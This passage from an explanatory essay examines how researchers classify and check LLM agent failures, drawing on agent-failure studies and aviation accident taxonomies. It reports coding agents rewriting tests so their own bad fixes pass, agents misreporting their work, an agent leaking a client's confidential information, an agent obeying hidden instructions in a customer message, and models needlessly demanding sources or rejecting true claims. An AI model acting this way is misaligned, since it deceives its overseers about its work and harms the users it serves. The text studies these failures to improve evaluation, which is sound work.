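| Stops too early | 6.2% |
| Doesn't check the result, or checks only part | 8.2% |
| Checks the result incorrectly | 9.1% |

The group totals were calculated by hand. Since the 14 shares add up to 100%, they are shares of the failures found, and a single run can contain several. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still gives older figures of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for the three groups and mentions more than 200 transcripts. These numbers probably come from an earlier version of the study. The current shares come from 1,642 transcripts of seven systems, which ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those models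 are now old, so the shares are a poor guide to which failures are most common today.

In one case of withheld information, an agent in charge of a phone app had the required username format but didn't send it to the supervising agent. The supervisor didn't request it and kept failing to log in. In a case of incomplete verification, ChatDev's reviewers approved a chess program because the code compiled, without checking that it followed the rules of chess.

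The kappa of 0.88 is high, but it may overstate the codebook's reliability because the annotators had spent about ten hours settling their disagreements and rewriting the definitions. A later round is better evidence because annotators applied the finished definitions to two systems that had not been used to develop them. Kappa in that round was 0.79.

A model judge, OpenAI's o1, did most of the labelling, and 1,432 of the 1,642 transcripts have only its labels. When the researchers gave it the definitions and some worked examples, its kappa with the human experts was 0.77, compared with 0.58 without the examples. It found 77% of the failures the humans had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs.

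The first 150 transcripts averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and each of the six experts spent a little over 20 hours on them. Even if no two experts read the same transcript, they would have had to cover about five lines a second. Much of a transcript is program code and log output that an expert can safely skip, but nobody reads every message at that speed. The experts probably found the most noticeable failures but missed some subtler ones.

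Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair two systems. In AG2, a toolkit they used for mathematics problems, they first added a verification section to the prompt, then split the work among a solver, a programmer and a verifier. In ChatDev, they first changed the prompts so that only a senior agent could end a discussion, then reorganised the process to continue until the chief technology officer agent approved the work or the process reached a limit. The table gives the share of tasks completed correctly.

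| System and test | Original | Better prompts | Reorganised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |
| ChatDev, writing whole programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, short coding problems | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

The largest gain, 15.6 percentage points, came from a test of only 32 tasks, on which ChatDev went from 8 working programs to 13. Cemri and colleagues themselves don't consider the ChatDev gains substantial. The mathematics results come from 200 problems and six repetitions. Better prompts clearly helped there, but reorganising the agents helped only with GPT-4o. Cemri and colleagues also didn't compare these repairs with ones by developers who had never seen the taxonomy, many of whom would have thought of telling the agents to check their work.

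### 150 software problems that tools failed to fix

In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) closely read transcripts from three tools run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from Python software projects. To solve a problem, a tool has to change the project's code so that the relevant tests pass. OpenHands and Tools + Claude are agents that decide their own next step, while Agentless follows a fixed sequence. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved between 49% and 53% of the problems.

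Two researchers first read 50 transcripts from OpenHands and wrote a codebook with nine categories, which took about 100 hours. The team then drew a random sample of 150 problems from the 329 that at least one tool had failed to solve. Four annotators coded the cases, with two working independently on each. They could assign several categories to a case, had to mark the step at which the decisive failure appeared, and could propose changes to the codebook at any time. This stage took 620 hours, or about four hours per problem. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.72 to 0.77, and a senior researcher ruled on the last few disagreements.

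They found 342 failures and sorted them into 25 subcategories. In an "evasive repair", the tool wraps the faulty code so it no longer crashes, without fixing the fault. In a "validation retreat", it changes a test so its own bad fix will pass. One tool's stated justification was that the altered test would "better match real Django usage" (Django is a toolkit for building websites).

The tools had similar scores but failed at different points. About half of Agentless's failures included an error in locating the fault. About half of each agent's failures included an error in the later cycle of testing and revising, a stage Agentless doesn't have.

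Liu and colleagues gave OpenHands a second agent as an adviser, with the list of failure modes in its prompt. The pair solved 24 of 108 problems on which OpenHands alone had failed. OpenHands might have solved some of these on any second attempt, but with a newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, it solved only 7 of the 108, so the adviser probably helped. It is harder to say whether the list of failure modes helped, because the researchers didn't test an adviser without it.

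Neither study would have satisfied Glaser, who wanted a theory of how the categories relate to one another. In *Remodeling Grounded Theory*, he complains of researchers who adopt the vocabulary and pick out single techniques while leaving the rest. Both studies borrow open coding and saturation but produce a list of failure modes, which is enough for an evaluator who only needs a list.

### Why definitions shift

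Readers also change their minds about what counts as a failure, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls "criteria drift". In that study, nine practitioners graded a model's attempts to pick out well-known names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had.

One reason is that people write definitions with particular cases in mind, and new cases raise questions that the definitions don't cover, as Everest's height did in the invented example. One participant, who had a rule about hashtags but had not considered what to do when the model turned "#Nike" into "Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also learn what their criteria are by grading.

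The other, more worrying reason is that evaluators may adjust their standards to suit the model. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how many outputs failed, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. An evaluator who loosened a standard this way while reading one model's transcripts would judge the next model more leniently.

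The study was small, and participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have settled with more practice. The researchers doubt it, and compare the situation to a court of law, where new cases keep raising new questions.

An evaluator who is counting failures needs to recode the earlier transcripts whenever a definition changes. Glaser advised against such recoding in large studies. If a new category appeared after hundreds of pages, he would code for it from there on, and return to the earlier pages only if the category mattered to the theory and was still yielding new ideas. That makes sense for building a theory, but an evaluator who adds "needless source demand" at transcript 80 of 100 and doesn't recode the earlier ones will report far too few cases.

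### What failed runs alone cannot show

Liu and colleagues coded only failed runs. This is an efficient way to find problems, but without successful runs for comparison, it can't show which problems cause a run to fail.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both kinds of run. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent checked its result incorrectly.

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
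|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Incorrect checking is less common in Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs than in GPT-OSS-120B's, but it is a better sign of failure for Gemini. Half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contain an incorrect check. If each model had as many failed runs as successful ones, 83% of Gemini's runs with an incorrect check would be failures, compared with 65% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Someone who read only failed runs would miss this and conclude that incorrect checking matters most for GPT-OSS-120B.

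Cemri and colleagues made a similar comparison for ChatDev and MetaGPT, another simulated software company, without telling the judge which runs had succeeded. In MetaGPT, agents disobeyed the task's requirements in 33.3% of successful runs and 16.7% of failed ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Failure to recognise when to stop appeared only in failed runs, and Cemri and colleagues call failures of this sort more "fatal" than others, but the sample is too small to support that claim. The percentages fit 30 runs of each system, with 38 failures and 22 successes in total. Only four runs would then have had this problem, and if it had occurred at random, all four would have been failures about 15% of the time.

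A sample of failures also leaves out every run that reached the right result by breaking a rule or by faulty reasoning. To find those, evaluators have to read successful runs, which is tedious because most contain nothing of interest.

### Failures nobody thought to count

Evaluators read transcripts despite the drawbacks because reading reveals failures that nobody had planned to look for. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act for different people or companies, such as a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's. They identified 20 failure modes by combining automatic tagging, open coding and human checks on more than 2,500 runs.

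In one run, an agent preparing a legal document reported that an expert's report had not been provided, but another agent had the report and the first had never asked for it. The score for the finished document did not reflect such false statements. In another run, two agents agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten outcome checks, although one had disclosed confidential information about its client's responsibility for the incident. In the whole collection, the researchers found no agent that checked another agent's factual claim against a source.

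Once somebody has noticed such a failure, an evaluator can often write an automatic check for it and count it across thousands of runs. For example, software can easily compare "not provided" with a list of the files that other agents hold. The people who want finer outcome scores may be right about how to measure a failure, but somebody has to read transcripts first to find out that it needs measuring. Models can now do some of this reading, as they did for the categories in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*.

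The main weakness of this approach is that its categories depend on which transcripts people read and who reads them. In MAST, withholding information from another agent is a failure because the agents in a team work for the same user. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, an agent that keeps its client's highest price secret is doing its job. Their list of failures includes collusion between buyers and leaks of private information, which have no counterpart in MAST because its agents had nobody to collude against and no competing clients to protect.

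Even within one system, the mix of failures changes with the task. When AG2 ran on GPT-4o, the judge found 0.53 system design issues per run on school mathematics and 1.19 on olympiad problems. Shekkizhar and colleagues sensibly make claims about which failures occur, but not about how common each one is elsewhere.

The interests of the people who read the transcripts are harder to correct for than the sample. Cemri and colleagues say they concentrated on failures that better system design might prevent, and their largest group is called "system design issues". It includes agents that disobey the task's requirements, which someone who trains models might blame on the model. Liu and colleagues divide their failures into locating the fault, repairing it, and testing the repair. Tools like Agentless already divided the work into almost exactly these stages, and the two annotators who wrote the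 first codebook had done research on automated program repair. The division may well be the right one for people who build such tools, but safety researchers reading the same 150 cases might have made a main category of agents that rewrite a test to pass their own bad fix, which Liu and colleagues list as one of 25 subcategories.

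## Should a category name what happened or why?

If a coding agent rewrites a test so that its own bad fix will pass, anyone can confirm this by comparing the two versions of the test, but it is much harder to say why the agent did it. The agent may have misunderstood what the test was for, or its training may have rewarded passing tests by any means. A developer would want to know which, because a clearer task description might solve the first problem but not the second.

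"False rejection" and "needless source demand" both describe symptoms. Hollnagel wanted investigators to list symptoms and causes separately, and a taxonomy for airline pilots that put both in one list had problems.

### One list for airline errors and their causes

Airline crews in the United States can report incidents voluntarily under a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) programme designed to find causes rather than to punish. Each report includes a short account in the crew member's own words, and analysts have to read these one by one to find patterns. *Development of a Taxonomy of Causal Contributors* (Krokos and Baker, 2005) describes how the American Institutes for Research, working for the FAA with the airline American Eagle, built a taxonomy called ACCERS to make this easier. The developers had considered HFACS but found it too coarse to identify specific problems or suggest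 remedies.

The researchers collected about 300 possible causes from incident reports, textbooks and theories of error, then merged overlapping ones until 94 were left. For example, "ATC [air traffic control] Miscommunication" and "ATC Communication too Fast" both became "Communication/Advocacy".

Next, 27 pilots each sorted the 94 factors into as many folders as they liked. A pair of factors scored 1 if a pilot put them in the same folder, 2 if in the same subfolder and 0 otherwise. The researchers added up each pair's scores, divided the total by the largest total and subtracted the result from 1 to get a distance between 0 and 1. Software then grouped the factors that were close together.

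When the researchers asked statistical software for exactly seven groups, it produced groups of a sensible size that nobody could interpret. Another method, with a threshold adjusted to even out the sizes, gave nine groups that made more sense. Three senior pilots then settled the categories by reducing these nine to seven and deciding which factors belonged in each.

The researchers then removed some repeats, and more than 100 pilots sorted the remaining 91 factors into the seven categories. For 35 factors, no more than half of these pilots agreed with the senior pilots' choice. Many of the 35 were results, such as "Late to Descent" and "Failure to Use Autopilot". The senior pilots had put these under Human Error, but other pilots often put them under Human Factors. The senior pilots reviewed the disputed factors and agreed on a category for each.

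In June 2004, six raters from the airline, the FAA and the pilots' union tried the taxonomy on 44 real reports. Each rater independently chose a primary cause and, if they saw one, a secondary cause for each report. On average, 70% of them agreed on the primary category. A multi-rater version of kappa was 0.44 on the 36 reports that all six had coded and 0.40 on all 44. The researchers then clarified the definitions. In August, five raters, several of them from the first test, coded 28 reports, and kappa was 0.42.

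| Category | Kappa in June (36 reports) | Kappa in August (28 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Airspace or air traffic control | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Organisational factors | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Weather or environment | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Policies or procedures | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Human error | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Human factors | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Human Error and Human Factors did worst in June. Krokos and Baker think this was mainly because Human Error usually named what the pilot did wrong, while Human Factors named what had led to it. If a tired pilot sets the wrong altitude, both categories fit. In 9 of the 44 reports, some raters gave Human Error as the primary cause and Human Factors as the secondary, while most of the others did the reverse. These raters apparently understood the report in much the same way but disagreed about which part was the primary cause. The clearer definitions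 helped a little, but the same swap appeared in 8 of the 28 reports in August.

It would be wrong to conclude that raters can't agree about causes. Hardware and air traffic control are causes too, and agreement on them was good, presumably because a pilot's account mentions a broken instrument or a late instruction. Raters more often have to infer fatigue or distraction. (The figures for single categories are also unstable with so few reports, which may be why Organisational Factors fell so far.)

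Krokos and Baker recommended removing Human Error from the list of causes. The reporting form would ask crew members what went wrong and then, on a separate screen, why. Both tests used the single list, so they don't show how much separating the questions would help, but it would at least prevent the swaps. It also deals with another difficulty they point out, that the same action can be a result in one incident and a cause in another. A list of actions can't settle this in advance, because missing a radio call, for example, may be the whole error or the reason a pilot flew at the wrong altitude.

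### Two questions about coding agents

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked separately what happened and why. They studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 software projects. They counted a failure only if the developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done.

GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted 29,896 such episodes. In a second pass, the same model removed almost half of them, often because the developer had not actually complained or because the log didn't show that the agent was at fault. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% genuine. Two researchers developed the codebook from a sample of 100 episodes and revised it over three rounds. GPT-5.4 then labelled every episode for symptom, cause, damage and how it ended. An episode could have several symptoms and several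 causes.

| Symptom | Share of episodes | Cause often assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Violates an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Fails to follow a clear instruction (74%) |
| Misreads what the developer wants | 27.0% | Instruction was underspecified (44%) |
| Misreports its own work | 22.6% | Cannot determine (48%) |
| Writes faulty code | 17.8% | Cannot determine (50%) |
| Misdiagnoses the project | 11.6% | Acts before gathering enough information (41%) |
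| Does more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Expands the scope of the task (67%) |

A seventh symptom, malformed commands, appeared in 2.9% of episodes.

Some of these causes are informative. If agents misdiagnose projects because they act too soon, a developer can make them read more files first. If they misread requests because the requests are vague, they could ask a question, such as whether "pagination" means numbered pages or endless scrolling. But two of the causes merely restate the symptom. An agent is said to do more than the developer asked because it expanded the scope of the task, and to violate a constraint because it failed to follow instructions. Dekker and Woods make the same complaint about accident investigation. Separate columns for symptoms and causes don't prevent this, so a codebook also needs a rule that a cause must add information that a rater couldn't get from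 the symptom.

When two of the researchers independently labelled 100 episodes, they chose the same symptoms for 79% of them but the same causes for only 65%. GPT-5.4 matched the researchers' final labels on 84% of symptoms and 72% of causes. These percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement, as kappa would be, and 100 episodes are too few to measure the gap precisely.

Tang and colleagues also let raters answer "Cannot determine", and GPT-5.4 did so for 26.9% of episodes. That seems better than guessing in those cases, because a log can show that the code didn't work but leave out the project files that would explain why.

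Several of the main findings don't depend on causes. In 90.5% of episodes the developer lost only time or trust, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Only 9.3% of episodes had a resolution in the log, and in 91.5% of those the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. Command-line agents violated constraints in 49.5% of episodes, compared with 32.3% for agents built into a code editor, but wrote faulty code less often (8.5% vs. 22.9%). From February 2025 to April 2026, failures per developer message declined, but constraint violations and false reports of success made up a growing share of failures.

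The study covers only failures that developers complained about. Bugs they fixed without complaining don't appear in the log, so the study probably undercounts faulty code.

Conventional software offers better evidence of causes, because developers keep records of their repairs. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, sampled 385 faults from 40 agent software projects and used accepted fixes as evidence of their root causes. Mismatched data formats accounted for 28.0% of the faults, and changes in other software the projects relied on accounted for 21.9%. But most of these faults were in the code around the model. When a model stops rejecting true claims after another round of training, no edited line of code shows what had been wrong.

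### From where a failure happened to how

Some failures produce no complaints because nobody notices them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examined 22 silent failures over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. A failure was silent if the automatic checks showed no problem while it was happening.

Wu first sorted the failures by location, meaning the job or file that had failed, but discarded that draft because the same mechanisms kept appearing in unrelated jobs. Knowing the location does little to predict where the problem will turn up next, but one automatic check for a mechanism can protect every job. In one case, Wu added a missing line to a script, and two days later an automatic tool made the same mistake in eight others.

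The final taxonomy has five classes:

- quirks of the operating environment (1 incident)
- wrong assumptions about inputs or installation (4)
- errors that the software hides or strips of useful detail (5)
- fabrication (4)
- skipped operational steps and blocked diagnostic tools (8)

In one fabrication incident, a malformed character made a request fail, and a logging function wrote the error messages into the data that a language model was about to summarise. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent this to the owner as a routine report.

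This incident is hard to attribute to a single cause. Wu distinguishes the trigger (the malformed character) from the amplifier, a design flaw that spreads the problem (the logging function), and the concealer, whatever keeps people from noticing. Removing the malformed character would have fixed this incident, but the next error message would have reached the model the same way. Wu recommends repairing amplifiers and concealers because new triggers will always appear.

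The case for sorting by mechanism is persuasive, but these categories are untested. Wu and Claude, which helps run the system, classified the incidents without independent raters, who might well have sorted them differently. The last class combines two unrelated mechanisms, and fabrication is a symptom, not a mechanism, since Wu defines it by the false report the user receives. In one of the four fabrication incidents, a simple script produced the false report by filling a weekly review with leftover headings after the model failed to respond. A rater could just as reasonably have filed that incident under hidden errors.

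Wu's longest case also shows that one symptom can have many possible causes. Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days. Wu ruled out six explanations, including the disk's format and file ownership, before the operating system's log showed that a security setting was blocking scheduled jobs. The same setting had blocked some of the diagnostic tools, and Wu's software had recorded their empty output as normal.

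### What a model says about its own reasons

Raters cannot reliably learn why a model failed by reading its written reasoning or asking it to explain, because either account can leave out something that influenced the answer.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models questions along with a user preference, such as the user's politics, that could affect the answer. When an answer matched the preference, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned deciding to tailor it. For every model, this was less common when the preference came from a tool than when the same words were in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The exact rates depend on which model judges the reasoning, but a second judge found the same pattern. Since agents get much of their information from tools, a rater who trusted their reasoning would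 often miss this kind of cause.

Reasoning can also contain errors that don't affect the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions from Gemma-2-9B, a small and fairly old model, corrupted one step in each and had the model continue from there. It reached a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, compared with 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. A rater who finds a faulty step in an easy problem therefore hasn't necessarily found the cause of a wrong answer. Jia and Mu also report that the model silently ignored the corrupted step in 45.3% of all cases, but this figure is less reliable because the share of recovered answers that the judge put in this category ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions.

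Explanations after the fact have a different weakness. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, with an average confidence of 88%, and usually assigned the teenager's formal answer to an adult. After it was told the correct answers, 68 of its 114 explanations attributed the error to stereotypes. That may well be right, but anyone who knew the correct answers could have guessed this, so the explanation is not evidence that the model had special insight into its own error. The test also used only three texts.

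Written reasoning is more useful when it contradicts what the model does. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examined poker-playing agents that wrote down their estimates and the rule they would apply before each decision. Anthropic's Haiku misapplied its stated rule in 33.4% of interpretable errors, compared with 8.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, whose errors more often began with bad estimates. A rater can check for such a contradiction without assuming that the written reasoning produced the decision. The two models would also need different fixes, although both made bad decisions.

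### Changing the supposed cause

A claim about what causes a failure implies that removing the cause will make the failure rarer. An evaluator can often test this on a model by changing one thing and running the same task again.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the procedure. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies, then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a whole number from 0 up to one less than the first value and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed max and min to a and b, without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in only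 1 of 30.

That result shows only that the names mattered. The investigator also tried other names, and "upper" and "lower" triggered the error while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. This supports the more specific explanation that Gemma relied on names that suggest a range instead of following the arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues still treat only the measured effects of the edits as established, because they expect many of the investigator's explanations to be partly wrong. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, so evaluators can afford to test the common failures in a taxonomy.

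In the same way, an evaluator could test why a model asks for sources it doesn't need. Suppose a model asks for a source in 24 of 30 runs of a proofreading task, and its system prompt tells it to "verify all claims". If deleting that instruction reduces the number to 4 of 30, but deleting an unrelated instruction of similar length leaves it at 23, the "verify all claims" instruction is very probably a cause. Without the second deletion, the evaluator couldn't rule out that any change to the prompt would have had the same effect.

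Fixing an error doesn't by itself show what caused it. When Lai told DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as an expert in entertainment journalism, the model reversed about half of its repeated false rejections, but this doesn't show that it had rejected those stories for lack of expertise.

Correcting a suspected mistake and rerunning the task often shows that a plausible diagnosis was wrong. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read the logs of failed runs by a team of agents and propose where each attempt had gone wrong. They then edited the suspected step and ran the task three more times from that point. A diagnosis passed if at least two of the three runs succeeded, and failed if the agents carried out the edit but made little or no further progress. Of 234 diagnoses on three sets of tasks, 49 passed, 46 failed, 16 led to some progress, and 123 were inconclusive, often because the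 agents couldn't carry out the edit.

One failed diagnosis was that a web-browsing agent hadn't found a file, when it had already opened that file. The 49 diagnoses that passed are also uncertain, since some runs might have succeeded on a second attempt without any edit. Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each repair the same failure. A codebook that requires one cause per failure may therefore make coders name a single cause when there isn't just one.

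Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, proposes a way to account for luck. The evaluator returns to a step, lets the model decide again without any edit, and measures how often the run still fails. Every later step is also rerun, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new decision still makes failure less likely. If an agent issues a refund because a customer's message contained hidden instructions, the decisive step is probably the one where it decided to refund, not the later one where it sent the money. When a failure requires two separate errors, preventing either would avert it, so testing each alone would assign each the full blame. Shah's method divides the blame between them, but Shah has so far validated it only on artificial cases with known causes.

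Some tasks are hard to rerun. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns repaired programming and mathematics tasks, but for web browsing it uses a model to predict whether the repair would have worked. That prediction is also an inference, so it needs testing as much as the original diagnosis did.

Evaluators can also plant a fault, so they know the cause in advance. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) took successful agent runs and made them fail by introducing faults, such as an ignored instruction. Such cases can show whether raters identify the cause correctly, whereas agreement shows only that they gave the same answer. In the paper's experiments, GPT-5.1 was the best model at diagnosing failures without extra structure, and it was right only 18% of the time. Natural failures may be even harder to diagnose, because they can have several causes.

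Few evaluators will test every failure, so a codebook should record how well each cause is supported. The entries might look like this, with invented cases:

| Symptom | Supposed cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Needless source demand | The system prompt says to verify all claims | Tested: 24 of 30 runs with the instruction, 4 of 30 without it |
| False rejection | The event happened after the model's training data ends | Inferred from the date |
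| Needless source demand | Cannot determine | None |

A developer could reasonably change the prompt based on the first entry. For the second, it would make sense to give the model a recent news report and see whether it still rejects the claim.

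## Do different raters assign the same category?

In the studies below, raters nearly always agreed on whether an answer was right, but their agreement on the type of failure ranged from very good to barely above chance. A developer who changes a prompt because one rater blamed it for a failure therefore risks acting on a judgment that another rater wouldn't share.

### The accident codes that raters chose

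Researchers have been measuring agreement on HFACS, the aviation taxonomy with 19 categories, since at least 2001. They usually gave two specially trained raters many written accident reports to classify. The pairs generally reached reasonable agreement, sometimes after 10 to 16 hours of training.

For more detail, the US military added 147 specific codes, such as "checklist error" and "overconfidence". O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, tested this version on 123 Navy and Marine Corps aviators training as safety officers. After two hours of practice with the codes, each aviator read about one of two real accidents (one aeroplane, one helicopter) and marked the codes that applied.

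O'Connor's measure of agreement compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random answers would produce. For a yes-or-no code it comes to roughly

agreement = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of raters who selected the code. The result is 1 if everybody or nobody selects it, and 0 if half do. O'Connor counted 0.6 or more as substantial agreement.

Among the codes that most aviators rejected, 72% met this standard for the aeroplane accident and 88% for the helicopter accident. No code selected by at least half of the aviators met it in either accident. The aviators easily agreed that the physical environment played no part in the accidents, but not on what had caused them.

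The 0.6 standard is stricter than it looks, since about 89% of raters have to give the same answer to reach it. A code for inadequate command oversight narrowly failed although 87.7% of the aviators had selected it. But most of the selected codes fell much further short, and a comparison with two experts also suggests weak agreement. The experts found 21 codes that applied to the aeroplane accident. The aviators agreed with them more often than chance on six of these and less often than chance on eight.

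O'Connor suspects raters were choosing between codes that overlap. For example, the official definition of "complacency" mentions "an attitude of overconfidence", but overconfidence has its own code. O'Connor thinks the military could drop or merge at least a third of the codes.

Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), two of whom developed HFACS, reviewed the evidence in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*. They found 14 papers with data on reliability and concluded that most reported acceptable levels. Agreement was better when raters had more training and when researchers kept closer to the original framework.

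Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter to the journal that only six of the 14 papers had specifically examined agreement between raters. The review listed three studies of the military version as "reliable" because their overall figures were acceptable, although the studies themselves attributed those figures to agreement on codes that obviously didn't apply. Two of the other three studies had found HFACS unreliable, and the third, which was favourable, had only two raters. Burnham added that the Air Force had stopped using the military version for two classes of ground accident because it was unreliable.

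In a published reply to Burnham, Shappell said that the 147 codes "are not HFACS" but the military's own addition, and that it would have been more sensible to cut their number than to abandon the framework. This is a fair defence of the 19 categories, because raters can disagree about "overconfidence" and "complacency" while agreeing that the problem was the pilot's state of mind. It doesn't answer Burnham's main objection, which is that the overall agreement figure can be high because raters agree about everything that didn't happen. The same objection applies to any AI taxonomy with dozens of categories, most of which don't fit any given transcript.

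The largest test of the original framework supports the developers more than the critics. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) asked 125 safety professionals recruited from two-day training workshops to classify 95 causes from real accidents, five for each of the 19 categories, and to repeat the task two weeks later. Agreement was acceptable overall, both between raters and between each rater's two attempts. But five categories fell below the minimum standard, including skill-based errors and decision errors, which are basic to the scheme.

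These raters also had an easier job than most because they only had to sort causes that somebody had already found. A person reading an AI transcript has to notice the failure before classifying it, and two raters can disagree at either step.

### When the order of the tests decides the label

Raters who understand a failure the same way may still label it differently if it fits two categories. Airline raters did this when they had to name a single primary cause. A fixed rule for choosing between categories removes that disagreement, but the rule may determine the results.

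Suppose a model replies to a true claim, "Octopuses have one heart. Send me a source if you want me to explain three." This is both a false rejection and a needless source demand. If the codebook allows only one label, a rater or a program has to test the categories in some order and stop at the first that fits. Here are 100 invented failures:

| What the reply contains | Failures | Label if false rejection is tested first | Label if source demand is tested first |
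|---|---|---|---|
| False rejection only | 30 | False rejection | False rejection |
| Needless source demand only | 20 | Source demand | Source demand |
| Both | 40 | False rejection | Source demand |
| Neither | 10 | Other | Other |

False rejections make up 70% of the failures with one order and 30% with the other, even though the replies are the same and every rater might agree about what each reply contains.

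Beesetty (2026) ran into this problem in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, a study that originally aimed to compare how twelve models fail at school mathematics in eleven languages. Each model attempted up to 198 translated word problems, and 2,316 of the attempts were usable. The word problems were versions of only eight basic problems with different numbers.

A model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, received each question, the correct answer and the model's full response. It decided whether the response was right and quoted any evidence of three kinds of failure:

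- Compositional Collapse: the model notices a necessary part of the problem, then drops or misuses it.
- Reasoning Drift: the early steps are correct, but a later error spreads through the rest.
- Format Instability: the response breaks a required format.

A program then gave each wrong answer a single label, testing for Collapse first. Answers with no evidence for any of the three categories went into a fourth.

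The same error could fit both Collapse and Drift. In an invented problem, a bakery sells 20 loaves a day from Monday to Friday and half as many on Saturday. Asked for the weekly total, a model writes that Saturday's sales are lower, then multiplies 20 by 6 and answers 120 instead of 110. This is Collapse because the model identified the Saturday rule and then dropped it, but it is also Drift because its early steps were correct and a later one was wrong.

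In Beesetty's data, 775 of the 1,546 failures (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, and in 761 of these the two categories were Collapse and Drift. Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models when it was tested first, but Drift was the most common in eleven of them when the test for Drift came first. Across all possible orders, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

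| Model | Most common label, Collapse tested first | Most common label, Drift tested first | Failures with evidence for more than one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Collapse (66.1%) | Drift (54.2%) | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Collapse (50.0%) | Drift (77.4%) | 38.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Collapse (62.5%) | Collapse (51.6%) | 10.9% |
| Neural-Chat-7b | Collapse (90.2%) | Drift (73.9%) | 72.3% |

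The order can even reverse which model appears more prone to Collapse. When Collapse comes first, it accounts for a larger share of Neural-Chat-7b's failures than of Claude Haiku 4.5's. When Drift comes first, a hand calculation from the table suggests that Collapse's share is about 18% for Neural-Chat-7b and 36% for Haiku.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose most common failure stayed the same. It was also the judge, so it classified its own failures. Those failures may have been easier to classify, or it may have been quicker to settle on one explanation for them. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

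Beesetty withdrew the claim that Collapse was the dominant failure and instead reported the share of failures with any evidence of Collapse, which doesn't depend on the order. That share was at least half for every model, but it still depends on whether the judge's evidence was reliable.

### Two people and one judge

Beesetty had native speakers, one for each of the eleven languages, read 179 of the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts or the category names. They marked each answer right or wrong and, for wrong answers, said whether the model had identified an important detail but later ignored or mishandled it.

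The native speakers and the judge had a kappa of 0.932 on whether the answer was right. On the 142 answers that the speakers considered wrong, their kappa for Collapse was 0.093. Raw agreement was only 50.7%, and chance alone would have given 45.7%, so this kappa is not low because one answer is rare, the effect described earlier.

| | Native speaker says Collapse | Native speaker says no Collapse |
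|---|---|---|
| Judge says Collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Judge says no Collapse | 14 | 34 |

Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language rate the same 142 answers. This second group marked 21 of them "unclear". On the other 121, the two groups of people had a kappa of 0.659, so the category was clear enough for people to use, and the problem was in the judge or its instructions. With only the earlier figures, an evaluator might reasonably have given up on the category as too vague.

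Beesetty then reran the same model with the exact instructions the people had received. It gave a definite label to 106 of the 121 answers.

| Raters compared | Answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First and second native speakers | 121 | 0.659 |
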